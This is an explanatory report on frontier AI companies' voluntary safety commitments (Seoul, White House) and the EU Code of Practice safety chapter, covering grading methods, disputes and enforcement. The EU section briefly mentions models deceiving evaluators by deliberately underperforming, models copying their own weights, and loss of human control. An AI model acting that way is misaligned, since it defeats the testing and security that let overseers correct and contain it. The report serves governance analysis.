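| Commitment | Outcome | What each company promised |
|---|---|---|
| I | Managing risk | Assess risks before deploying a model and, as appropriate, before and during training |
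| II | Managing risk | Set thresholds for intolerable risk and check whether a model has breached them |
| III | Managing risk | Explain how it will choose and apply mitigations that keep risk within the thresholds |
| IV | Managing risk | Set out what it will do if a model reaches a threshold, and stop if it cannot bring the risk down |
| V | Managing risk | Keep investing in its ability to do all of this |
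| VI | Accountability | Keep to commitments I to V, and assign roles and enough resources to do so |
| VII | Transparency | Tell the public how it is carrying out commitments I to VI, with exceptions for sensitive information |
| VIII | Transparency | Explain how, if at all, outsiders help to assess its models, its framework and its adherence to the framework |

Commitment II, on thresholds, is the most detailed. Each company sets the thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". The company should explain its choice, give examples, monitor how close a model is to breaching the thresholds, and respect any relevant international agreements that its home government has joined.

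The commitments don't define "intolerable", so each company decides what it means. A closing note lets companies base thresholds on a model's capabilities, risk estimates, safeguards, deployment setting, or other factors, as long as it is possible to assess whether a model has breached them. The UK guide had gone further, suggesting thresholds where several observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had met them.

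Companies also agreed to take advice on their thresholds from "trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate". A company's home government is that of the country where it has its headquarters, so Google's is the US government, although Google DeepMind is based in London. When companies assess a model's risks, they should consider the results of outside tests, again "as appropriate". Commitment VIII, to explain the part that outsiders play, includes the words "if at all", so a company that consults no outsiders could meet it by saying so.

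Under the commitment on pausing (IV), a company continues to develop or deploy a model only if it assesses that the remaining risk would stay below its thresholds. If no mitigation can achieve this, the company commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The company makes the assessment itself, but the pledge has no exception for commercial pressure or competitors' actions. The UK government put this pledge near the top of its press release, in which Yoshua Bengio, who leads the International AI Safety Report, welcomed the promise to halt models that present extreme risks "until they can make them safe".

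In the preamble, which also matters to graders, the signatories affirm eight existing best practices, such as red teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), protecting model weights and reporting what models can do. These cover the same eight subjects, in the same order, as the commitments companies made to the White House in 2023. The signatories also reserve the right to change their approaches as the science develops, as long as they publicly explain the changes and their reasons.

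### Who signed and who published

Twenty companies have now signed. 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and NVIDIA joined the original sixteen, and the UK government added the new names to its list on 7 February 2025. The original signatories' frameworks were due before the AI Action Summit in Paris, which opened three days later. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list of published frameworks, gives this picture for December 2025:

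| Status | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Published a safety framework (12) | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI, xAI |
| Published a related document (2) | IBM, which summarised its existing governance practices; Samsung, which published a framework for AI that runs on devices |
| Published nothing (6) | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

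Some of the twelve were late. xAI had only a draft at the time of the Paris summit, and it also missed the 10 May 2025 date it had promised for a final version (Çelebi, 2025, *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*). The company has since finished the framework. An older copy of METR's list, which already included xAI's draft, still listed NVIDIA among the companies without a framework.

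A signatory with no framework could argue that it has nothing to report, because the commitments apply only to frontier models. The signatories defined these as models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones, and several of the six companies could say that their models fall short of that. This defence would be more convincing from a company that had made it publicly before the deadline. The UK government had described the original sixteen signatories as the most significant AI companies in the world, and the promise to publish was the only item with a fixed date.

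The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog non-profit, graded all sixteen original signatories just after the deadline. It found that ten, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had not publicly fulfilled every component of the pledge, and it gave six companies an F. The highest grade was a B-, for Anthropic, even though by this count six companies had fulfilled every component. The grades must therefore have depended on more than whether each component was present. One reason for the low grades was that the project considered all the companies' risk thresholds, including those of OpenAI and Microsoft, vague and incomplete.

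### One commitment applied to Meta's framework

Meta's framework shows how much the checklist can miss. The commitment on pausing (IV) splits fairly naturally into four items, and a grader can look for each in the passages METR quotes and in its table of common elements.

1. *Set out a process for a model that reaches a threshold.* Meta has moderate, high and critical thresholds and lists measures that it will take at the critical one. The item is met.
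2. *Continue only if the remaining risk stays below the threshold.* Meta stops if a model at the critical threshold "cannot be mitigated", which implies that it continues if mitigation works. The sentence does not say how much mitigation is enough, so a strict grader would mark the item as partly met.
3. *Do not develop a model whose risk cannot be kept below the threshold.* Meta writes that in this case "we will stop development". The item is met.
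4. *Do not deploy such a model.* METR counts Meta among the companies with conditions for halting deployment. The item is met.

With half a point for a partly met item, Meta scores 3.5 out of 4. But Meta bases its thresholds on how far a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a threat scenario. In one scenario, a small group of people with low or moderate skill consistently does complex laboratory work with biological agents.

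Suppose a new Meta model could guide such a group, but a competitor's model already on sale could do so equally well. On a literal reading, Meta's model would not uniquely enable anything, so it would stay below the critical threshold and the promise to stop would not apply, however dangerous the two models were. Meta scores 3.5 out of 4 on the checklist either way. The Seoul text does not clearly rule out such a threshold, because it lets the company choose the risk factors.

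Meta also promised protection against theft at the critical level only as far as is technically feasible and "commercially practicable". A grader checking for security measures (III) would find the passage and award the point. Since Meta judges what is commercially practicable, an outsider could hardly ever show that it had broken the promise.

The wording of the items also affects how many signatories pass. According to METR's table, six of the twelve published frameworks have conditions for halting both development and deployment. Amazon, Naver and xAI have them only for deployment, Magic and NVIDIA only for development, and Cohere for neither. Six of the twenty signatories pass if "not to develop or deploy" requires a company to promise both, and eleven pass if either promise is enough. The first reading fits the sentence better, since a company that is free to deploy an intolerably risky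 model has hardly kept the pledge.

Some graders have tried to assess more than whether a framework contains a relevant passage. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) includes a question for Seoul signatories about the status of their frameworks. The possible answers range from having no published framework, to still implementing one, to having "substantially implemented" one. The answers are only as reliable as the companies' own accounts of their progress.

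*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assesses the frameworks that twelve developers published after the Seoul summit. The median score was about 18%, and a company that adopted every leading practice already in use among its peers would score 54%. The paper attributes the low scores partly to commitments that, like Meta's, are often so vague that outsiders cannot predict what a company will do or tell whether it has kept its word.

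### The study of the White House commitments

Companies had already promised the White House that they would follow the eight practices in the Seoul preamble, which made possible a much larger exercise of the same kind. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies that had made those commitments. These were the first seven, eight that joined in September 2023, and Apple, which joined in July 2024.

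The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each an extract from the official wording, and gave a company 1 if it had published enough evidence to satisfy the indicator and 0 if it had not. They used only what the companies had released by 31 December 2024. Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, or 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. The ambiguous wording of the commitments was a main cause of disagreement.

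The average company scored about 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83.3% (25 of the 30 indicators), followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 76.7% and Microsoft with 73.3%. Apple scored lowest with 13.3%, though it had had the least time. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74.4%, against 40.7% for the other ten companies.

Protecting model weights had the lowest average of the eight commitments, at 17%, and eleven of the 16 companies scored zero. The 17% is from the paper's abstract. The results section gives 22.9%, which is inconsistent with the company scores. The commitment has three indicators, so the 16 companies could earn 48 points in total. The five companies that scored above zero earned at most two points each, which limits the total to 10 points, or 20.8%. A total of 8 points gives 17%.

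That 17% mostly measures what companies publish. The researchers acknowledge that a company may guard its weights well and say little about it, because details could help a thief. They still thought it fair to score public evidence, since the companies had made their promises publicly and spoken in favour of transparency. They also pointed out that at least one company satisfied each indicator on weights, so some disclosure must be possible.

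The highest average score, 92.2%, was for marking AI-generated audio and images. It was this high partly because half of the companies make no audio or image models and the researchers gave them the points by default. Companies that mostly do not develop models got no such credit on weight security, and scored zero if they disclosed nothing. The researchers saw this as a fault in the commitments, which the White House had addressed to companies with very different businesses, and recommended that future pledges target particular kinds of company.

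Some commitments were worded too loosely to score satisfactorily. Companies had promised to work on "protecting children", for instance, and Meta earned the point for its partnerships with two child-protection organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting sexual exploitation of children there. The researchers said they credited a constructive step even where a company's other behaviour contradicted it, and they doubted whether commitments this general mean much.

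Someone repeating the study with the eight Seoul commitments could more easily justify counting silence as a failure. Only one of the White House commitments was a promise to report publicly, whereas in commitment VII the Seoul signatories promised public transparency about how they carry out all of the first six. The promise has an exception for cases where publication would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit. Companies would probably rely on that exception for weight security in particular.

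### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

In 2025 campaigners used the Seoul commitments to judge a single release, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google made the model available to anyone on 25 March and published nothing about its safety tests that day. On 3 April a Google executive, Tulsee Doshi, told TechCrunch that the release was "experimental", that Google had already run safety tests, and that it would publish a model card when the model reached full production. A few days later Google did not answer when asked whether the UK AI Security Institute had tested the model.

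The first model card came out on 16 April, 22 days after the release, and contained only a short section on safety. On 28 April Google added a 17-page document with details of specific tests. It mentioned "third-party external testers" but did not name them.

On 29 August the campaign group PauseAI published an open letter from 60 UK parliamentarians to Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis. *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), which now has 63 signatories, accuses the company of "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". Its main charge concerns Commitment VIII, to explain what part outsiders play.

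Google DeepMind rejected the accusation. Nolan (2025) reported in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* that a spokesperson said the company was fulfilling its public commitments, including those from Seoul. The spokesperson also said that its models, Gemini 2.5 among them, underwent rigorous checks, "including by U.K. AISI and other third-party testers". Google told TIME that it had given Gemini 2.5 to outside experts including Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, and that it had shared the model with the UK institute only after the March release.

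Some of the charges are stronger than others. PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, a background paper for the letter, accuses Google of breaking only the spirit of the commitment to assess risks before deployment (I). That caution is justified, because Google says it tested the model internally before release, and it had promised to consider outside results only "as appropriate".

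It is also hard to prove from the Seoul text that a report was late, because the signatories set no deadline for reporting on a new model. Google's 2023 promise to the White House is a better basis for the complaint. Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) describes a pledge by companies to publish reports for all major public releases more powerful than the existing state of the art.

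PauseAI calls Google's failure to say whether governments had tested the model an explicit violation (VIII), and this is its best argument. Google had signed a promise to explain how outsiders were involved, but for about five months it said only that there were some, without naming them. Google could reply that the promise covers its general process and doesn't require it to list each model's testers. The wording allows that reading, but a company could then describe its usual practice and never reveal when it departed from it. A reader would want the explanation to include facts such as when the UK institute had access.

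The parliamentarians asked Google to define deployment as the point when the public can use a model, to publish a timetable for safety reports, and to name the testers of each model and the dates of their work. The Seoul text does not define "deploying", so a company can argue that an experimental release does not count. It also sets no deadline for safety reports and does not require companies to name testers or give the dates of their work. The original charge would probably have been easy to settle if the text had included these terms. The text also gives nobody the job of deciding whether a signatory has broken it, so the dispute between the parliamentarians and Google remains unresolved.

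Other signatories had done similar things. OpenAI published its safety report on Deep Research, a research tool, 22 days after launch, the same delay as Google's first model card. By the end of August, xAI had published no safety report for Grok 4, which it had released in July. Earlier in the year, OpenAI had announced that it would not publish a safety report for GPT-4.1 because it was "not a frontier model". The Seoul definition gives that argument some support, since OpenAI's own reasoning models beat GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, told TIME that his group had chosen Google because it was nearby. The letter is therefore evidence about Google's conduct but provides little evidence about how Google compares with the other signatories.

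### Weaker promises to pause

By July 2026 the largest AI companies had weakened key safety commitments, including their promises to pause, while their models grew more powerful, according to Future of Life Institute findings reported by Axios.

In the version of its framework published shortly before the Paris summit, Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of the protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". Google had signed the Seoul pledge nine months earlier without this condition.

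OpenAI's change was subtler. Its 2023 policy was to stop developing a model if the company could not bring the risk below critical. Version 2, which METR examined in December 2025, requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk while OpenAI develops a model that reaches the critical threshold. METR still counts this as a condition for halting development, and a grader using the Seoul text probably would too. But "sufficiently" gives outsiders less to check than a stated level of risk after mitigation.

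Anthropic went furthest. Its Responsible Scaling Policy reached version 2.2 in May 2025, and the company replaced it with version 3.0 in February 2026, according to METR's *Published company policies*. Semafor (2026), in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, reported that the new version dropped the pledge to pause development when adequate safeguards were missing, and that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

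Suppose Anthropic trains a model that crosses its threshold for biological weapons, the safeguards will take another three months, and a competitor is one month behind. Under version 2.2, Anthropic would have to halt. Under version 3.0, as Semafor describes it, the company could continue. That would conflict with the pledge Anthropic signed in Seoul (IV), which allows it to continue only if it assesses that the remaining risk would stay below its threshold, regardless of the competitor's position.

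Anthropic could defend itself with the preamble, in which signatories say that their approaches "may evolve in the future". That passage covers approaches "as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII", which include the pause pledge. On this reading, Anthropic may change its approach to pausing as long as it publicly explains why and still manages risks effectively. But every signatory could use the same defence for any commitment, and the text would then bind companies only to the three broad outcomes. In the pause pledge, the companies also "commit" not to develop or deploy, a stronger verb than they use for most of the list. Governments and researchers welcomed the pledge at the time as a real limit.

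Anthropic could also rewrite its thresholds to measure only the risk that a model adds to the risk from competitors' models. If a competitor had a comparable model, the added risk would be smaller, and continuing might not breach a threshold. This would resemble Meta's "uniquely enable" wording and be easier to reconcile with the letter of the Seoul text, but the promise would then concern how much danger a model adds rather than how dangerous it is.

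There is a serious argument for the new policy on its merits. If the most careful company stops and others do not, the most capable models will come from less careful companies, and the pause may not make anyone safer. Soares had raised a similar worry about the UK guide. The Seoul pledge partly addressed this worry because sixteen competitors made the same promise at once, but DeepSeek never signed, and six signatories had not published a framework by December 2025. A company might reasonably conclude that the others would not keep the promise. That would be a reason to renegotiate the pledge or withdraw from it openly, but continuing past the threshold would still be inconsistent with it.

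On a plain reading, version 3.0 as reported conflicts with the commitment on pausing. It may do better on other items, such as public transparency (VII), because Anthropic's page on the policy describes a rewrite built around Frontier Safety Roadmaps and Risk Reports. If all items have equal weight, a higher mark for transparency could hide the loss of the pause pledge in Anthropic's total.

Relative grades also conceal the change, because a company can stay first while its own promises weaken if its competitors' promises are no stronger. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) again gave Anthropic the highest overall grade, a C+, and ranked it first in five of the six areas, partly because of its comparatively established safety framework. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

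Graders also have to say which version of Anthropic's framework they used, because the company had reached version 3.4 by the time of METR's latest list. METR's December 2025 table lists six companies with conditions for halting both development and deployment, including Anthropic on the basis of version 2.2. If a grader marked version 3.0 as failing that item, the number would fall to five of the twenty signatories.

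## The safety and security chapter of the EU Code of Practice

The safety and security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice describes how companies that offer the most capable models can meet their legal duties in the EU. The European Commission's AI Office enforces those duties and has been able to fine companies since August 2026, whereas the parliamentarians who accused Google of breaking its Seoul promises had no authority to take their complaint to. The chapter is longer and more exact than the UK guide or the Seoul text. But signatories send most of their evidence to the AI Office, and outside graders see only what the companies choose or are required to publish.

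### The duties behind the chapter

*Article 55* of the AI Act, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, sets four duties for providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. They must evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial tests. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and keep the models and their physical infrastructure adequately secure.

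A model is classified as posing systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities". The law presumes that it does if the developer used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) to train it. The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel (European Commission, *Article 51*). A provider can contest the presumption by showing that the model's actual capabilities do not create such a risk (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025).

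The independent experts who chaired the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties. In a statement published with the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that the compute threshold might soon cover hundreds of models, many of them far from the frontier. They asked the Commission to update the threshold or clarify that it would enforce the duties only at the frontier. If it does neither, duties written for the largest developers will also apply to companies with much smaller budgets and less dangerous models.

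The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring older models into compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The chairs gave OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of models with these duties. All three were already on the market in July 2025, so the later deadline applies to them.

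### What a company gains by following the Code

Under Article 55(2), only providers that meet a European harmonised standard get a "presumption of conformity", though commentators often say that following the Code also gives one. Providers may rely on a code of practice only until such a standard is published.

A company that met a harmonised standard would be presumed to comply with the duties the standard covers, and the Commission would have to show otherwise. A company that follows the Code gets no such presumption, and the Commission decides whether its evidence is good enough. According to the Code's objectives, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance", so a company could keep every commitment in the chapter and still be in breach of the Act.

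Signing the Code has modest practical benefits. The European Commission and the AI Board, which brings together the member states, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. The Commission says signatories will have a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance by other methods.

As first adopted, Article 56 let the Commission give a code "general validity" across the EU. The Digital Omnibus on AI (2026), a package of amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026, changed the article's wording, so older commentary on the Code's legal status may be out of date.

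### The framework and the risks it covers

Signatories first commit to adopting a "state-of-the-art" safety and security framework, putting it into practice and keeping it up to date (commitment 1). In it they describe:

- how they assess and limit systemic risk, and when in a model's life they will run quick tests;
- how they decide whether a risk is acceptable;
- which safeguards each level of risk will require;
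- whether governments or other outsiders influence the decision to go ahead;
- who is responsible, and how they will update the document.

They also forecast when they will have a model that passes the highest risk tier any of their models has reached. The forecast can be a range of dates or a probability distribution. The Seoul signatories had promised to monitor how close a model was to a threshold, but not to predict when it would get there. A forecast helps with the overshooting that the UK guide warns about. If a company expects to reach the next tier in four months and the safeguards take six months to build, it will reach the tier two months before they are ready, even if it starts building them now.

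A company must approve its framework internally at least two weeks before it puts the model on the market. It must then review the framework at least every 12 months, or sooner if something undermines it, such as a serious incident. The review covers whether the framework will suit the models the company expects to have over the next year, as well as any times the company failed to follow the framework, and why.

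The chapter defines best practice as the methods that providers of these models accept as best at a given time, and the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology beyond that. The state-of-the-art requirement therefore rises as the field improves. A framework that met it in 2025 could fall short in 2027 even if the chapter's text stayed the same, so a grader has to decide which year's practice to compare the framework with.

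Signatories identify the risks their model creates in two ways (commitment 2). They search for possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, and decide which of them are systemic. Whatever that search finds, they must also assess four specified risks:

- *Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:* the model enables attacks or accidents, for example by making weapons much easier to obtain.
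- *Loss of control:* humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- *Cyber offence:* the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure.
- *Harmful manipulation:* the model helps someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

When enforcement began, the Commission said providers must address threats to fundamental rights as well as these four risks, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). In the chapter, fundamental rights are only one of the areas a company must search for risks. A grader who made them a fifth compulsory risk would be stricter than the text.

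For each risk, the company writes scenarios of how it could lead to harm.

### Testing, inside and outside the company

Signatories then analyse each risk (commitment 3). They gather background information, such as data on past incidents and on other models' abilities. They test the model, work out how harm could occur, and estimate its probability and severity. They may express the estimate in numbers, such as a percentage range and an amount of damage in euros, or in words such as "moderate". They keep monitoring after release.

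When testing a model, a company must put at least as much skill into drawing out its abilities as the people who might misuse it would. Its testers should have access, as appropriate, to a version with the fewest safeguards, and they must minimise the risk that the model deceives them by underperforming on purpose. The drafters suggest at least 20 business days for most tests.

Signatories must also bring in qualified outside evaluators who are independent of the company in finances, operations and management. The Seoul signatories had promised only to explain how, "if at all", outsiders were involved. The Code allows two exceptions, one of which applies when a company has searched early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. The company must then account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

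Otherwise, the model must be "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The company shows this with benchmark scores at most negligibly higher than the reference model's, and there must be no other reason to expect more risk. The reference model will usually have gone through the full process itself, but any model that was on the market before the chapter came out can also serve, unless there is reason to think its risks are unacceptable. A company can therefore skip outside evaluation by comparing a new model with one from early 2025 that no outsider evaluated. This only works if the new model is no more capable than the older one, so it should rarely help a company at the frontier.

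After release, signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering) where available, and to a version with the fewest safeguards. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and normally cannot delay publication of the findings for more than 30 business days.

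### Deciding whether to proceed

Commitment 4 is the part of the chapter closest to the thresholds in the earlier texts. For each of the four specified risks, a company must define tiers by what the model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. Without the last requirement, a company whose model had passed its highest tier would have no rule for what to do next.

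The company then explains how it uses the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and why that method keeps the risk acceptable. It adds a safety margin in case the model's capabilities improve after the tests, the tests underestimate the model, or people get around the safeguards. The Code does not specify how large the margin should be, only that it should be "appropriate" to the risk.

Signatories will proceed with "the development, the making available on the market, and/or the use" of a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. If they don't, or can foresee that they soon won't, they must act before proceeding. They can withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model, add safeguards, and assess it again.

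This promise has no exception for when a competitor is about to release a similar model. It is less clear whether a company must stop training. "Development" comes first in the list of activities, which suggests that it must, but every measure the drafters named for holding a model back concerns its availability to others. A company might therefore argue that it may continue training while it improves the safeguards. This reading would weaken the promise, because further training can make a model more dangerous to possess, but the wording "and/or" does not clearly rule it out.

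As under the Seoul commitments, each company decides what level of risk it accepts. But the Code requires the company to explain its decision to a regulator, which can disagree.

### Safeguards and security

Signatories must put in place safety mitigations that still work when people attack them, for instance by rewording forbidden requests or training the model further to remove its refusals (commitment 5). The chapter lists example mitigations, such as filtering training data and giving access only to vetted users, but leaves the choice to the company.

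The chapter is more specific about security (Commitment 6). A company must set a goal that names the attackers it intends to keep out. These must include insiders, a term that covers AI models that try to copy their own weights elsewhere. They must also include outside groups roughly as strong as ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation, with major attack infrastructure but no existing access to the company. A company has to plan for state hackers, who can have far larger budgets, only if it expects them, taking into account what its models can do. A company with a very capable model would struggle to argue that it doesn't expect them.

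The chapter lists many measures that serve this goal, including keeping a register of every device that stores unreleased weights, encrypting the weights, checking the backgrounds of staff who can read them, and running models inside isolated environments. A company may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. This makes a checklist unreliable, because a missing measure may have an adequate substitute.

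The security commitment does not apply to a model that is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download, since a thief would gain little from stealing it.

### Reports, responsibility and incidents

A company writes a safety and security model report before it puts a model on the market (commitment 7). The core of the report is a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margins and the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. The company also includes its relevant test results, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and a description of its safeguards and their limits. It adds any available reports from outside evaluators and explains how it expects to develop the model over the next six months.

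The AI Office must receive the report by the time the model goes on the market. A company acting in good faith may take up to 15 business days longer if it sends an interim version without delay. Google published its first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro 16 business days after the model's release, so it would have been late even with the extension. The comparison is unfair to Google in one respect, because the card was for the public and the Code's deadline applies to a report for the regulator. The Seoul text had no rule of this kind. Google had called its release experimental, but that argument would be weaker under the AI Act, which treats a model as placed on the market when its provider first makes it available there.

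Companies update the report when something undermines its justification, and at least every six months for their most capable models, with some exceptions.

Under Commitment 8, signatories assign people to oversee systemic risk, manage it, monitor that work, and assure the board that it is adequate. The chapter describes one arrangement that is sure to satisfy this requirement, in which a senior executive, such as a chief risk officer, monitors risk management and has no responsibility for research or products. Companies must also provide enough staff, money and computing power for these roles, and promote a healthy risk culture, for example through staff surveys and whistleblower protection.

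Signatories then commit to reporting serious incidents (commitment 9). The deadline for the first report depends on the harm and runs from the day the company becomes aware that its model was involved:

| Harm to which the model led, directly or indirectly | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days |
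| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

A company must report an incident if it reasonably suspects that the model caused the harm. It must then send further reports at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

Commitment 10, the last, covers records and publication. Companies keep detailed documentation on each model for at least 10 years and show it to the AI Office on request. They also publish summaries of their framework and model reports, subject to conditions that are important to graders.

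### Cyber offence, from identification to release

The following example uses invented numbers to follow one risk through the chapter. A company about to release a new model has to assess cyber offence because it is one of the four specified risks. The company writes a scenario in which a small criminal group with modest skills uses the model to attack several hospitals in the same week.

The company studies past attacks on hospitals and the abilities of rival models. It then tests a version of its own model that has no safeguards, giving it the tools such a group could obtain. The model breaks into a simulated hospital network in 9 of 30 attempts, or 30%. Outside evaluators prompt it more skilfully and succeed in 12 of 30, or 40%.

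Under the company's framework, a model reaches tier 2 when it breaks in without human help in at least half of its attempts. Tier 3 is for models that find unknown flaws and attack many well-defended networks at once. The new model succeeded in 40% of its attempts, which seems to put it below tier 2. But the outside testers' better result shows that the company's own tests missed some of the model's ability, and customers may later connect it to stronger tools. The company therefore applies a safety margin of 15 percentage points and treats any result of 35% or more as tier 2.

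At tier 2, the company accepts the risk only if its safeguards stop at least 99% of skilled attempts to get forbidden help. Its testers get past them in 4 of 100 attempts, so the company may not release the model. It adds a second filter on the model's answers, limits the most sensitive functions to vetted security firms, and repeats the whole assessment. This time, all 400 attempts fail. If the true failure rate of the safeguards were 1%, that result would happen less than 2% of the time, so the company has good evidence that it has met its criterion and can proceed.

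The company would describe the tiers, the margin and both rounds of testing in its model report, and note that its reasoning would no longer hold if, for example, someone published a reliable way to bypass the new filter.

The company chose every number that determined the outcome. A competitor with the same model might set tier 2 at 90% and release the model without the extra filter. It would have to convince the AI Office that its method kept the risk acceptable, which would be hard if the criminals in the scenario needed only one successful attack in ten. The Code leaves companies to set their own thresholds, but it makes a badly chosen threshold visible to a regulator.

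### What the AI Office sees and what the public sees

| Information | What the AI Office receives | What the company must publish |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | The full text within five business days of internal approval | A summary, under conditions |
| Model report | The full text, apart from removals that national security law requires | A summary with high-level results and safeguards, under conditions |
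| Samples from tests | At least five per relevant test, and more on request | Nothing |
| Serious incident reports | The first within 2 to 15 days, then updates | Nothing |
| Detailed records of architecture, tests and safeguards | On request | Nothing |

Companies have to publish summaries only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. They may remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. They don't have to publish a summary of the report on a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The AI Office must treat the information it obtains under Article 55 as confidential.

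There are good reasons to keep some of this private. A published list of the requests that get past a company's filter would help attackers, and companies would probably tell the regulator less if competitors could read the answer. But a gap in a public framework is therefore weak evidence that a company has departed from the Code, because the missing passage may be in the version the AI Office holds.

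Mistral's case shows how much the AI Office's view of a company could differ from that of outside graders. According to METR's list, Mistral had published no framework by December 2025, although it had promised one in Seoul. It has signed the Code, which requires it to have a framework and give the full text to the AI Office if one of its models poses systemic risk. Outside graders might know nothing about that document until Mistral published a summary, and so keep giving the company a zero.

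A public framework can also look better than the evidence behind it. In the hospital example, the public summary could truthfully report that the company had judged the cyber risk acceptable after adding safeguards, without mentioning the 4 successful attacks in 100 or that the line was at 50%. A grader looking for a statement on cyber risk would award the point whether or not the summary included those figures.

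The chapter still has advantages as a yardstick, because it has numbered commitments, defined terms and four named risks. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called it the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects companies to test and secure their models, and thought it might shape expectations worldwide. The chairs hoped it would be a starting point for global standards, whereas the UK guide explicitly offered a menu of options. Researchers have compared companies' frameworks with the Code's requirements, though they too could use only public documents.

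### Who signed

| Position | Companies on the Commission's list |
|---|---|
| Signed the whole Code (21) | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral AI, Cohere, IBM, ServiceNow, Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs, WRITER, Bria AI, Pleias, LINAGORA, Almawave, Fastweb, Domyn, Dweve, Open Hippo, AI Studio Delta |
| Signed only the safety and security chapter (1) | xAI |

Meta is the most prominent company that declined to sign the Code, as Joana Soares (2026) notes in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Meta has to satisfy the Commission by other means on everything the Code covers, while xAI has to do so only on transparency and copyright, the subjects of the other two chapters.

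The number of signatories is a poor measure of how many companies follow the safety chapter. The chapter is relevant only to providers of models with systemic risk, and many of the 21 signatories are small firms whose models may never qualify. Of the twelve companies that had published safety frameworks after Seoul, seven have signed this chapter: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. G42, Magic, Meta, Naver and NVIDIA have not. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of the largest Chinese developers, have not signed either.

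The signatories have set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to apply the Code consistently. They can use it to agree with the regulator on what ambiguous terms such as "appropriate" mean, but graders outside the taskforce may interpret those terms differently.

### Enforcement since August 2026

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can evaluate models itself, restrict their access to the market, and fine a provider up to 3% of its global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The AI Office can also demand documents and order corrective measures.

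In July 2025 the drafting chairs called for a reporting channel for whistleblowers and a safety unit of 100 people. The Commission met the first request when enforcement began, opening a whistleblower tool along with a complaints tool. It also appointed Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford as lead scientific adviser, as The Brussels Times reported in *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts supports the work and can alert the Commission to a model that may pose systemic risk. Its chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, helped to grade six companies against the UK guide in 2023 and had argued that voluntary self-regulation was not enough.

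The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information that month, on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and on 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set of requests concerned safety, security, independent external evaluations and monitoring after release, all of which the safety chapter covers. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data. The Commission did not name the recipients, but Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models.

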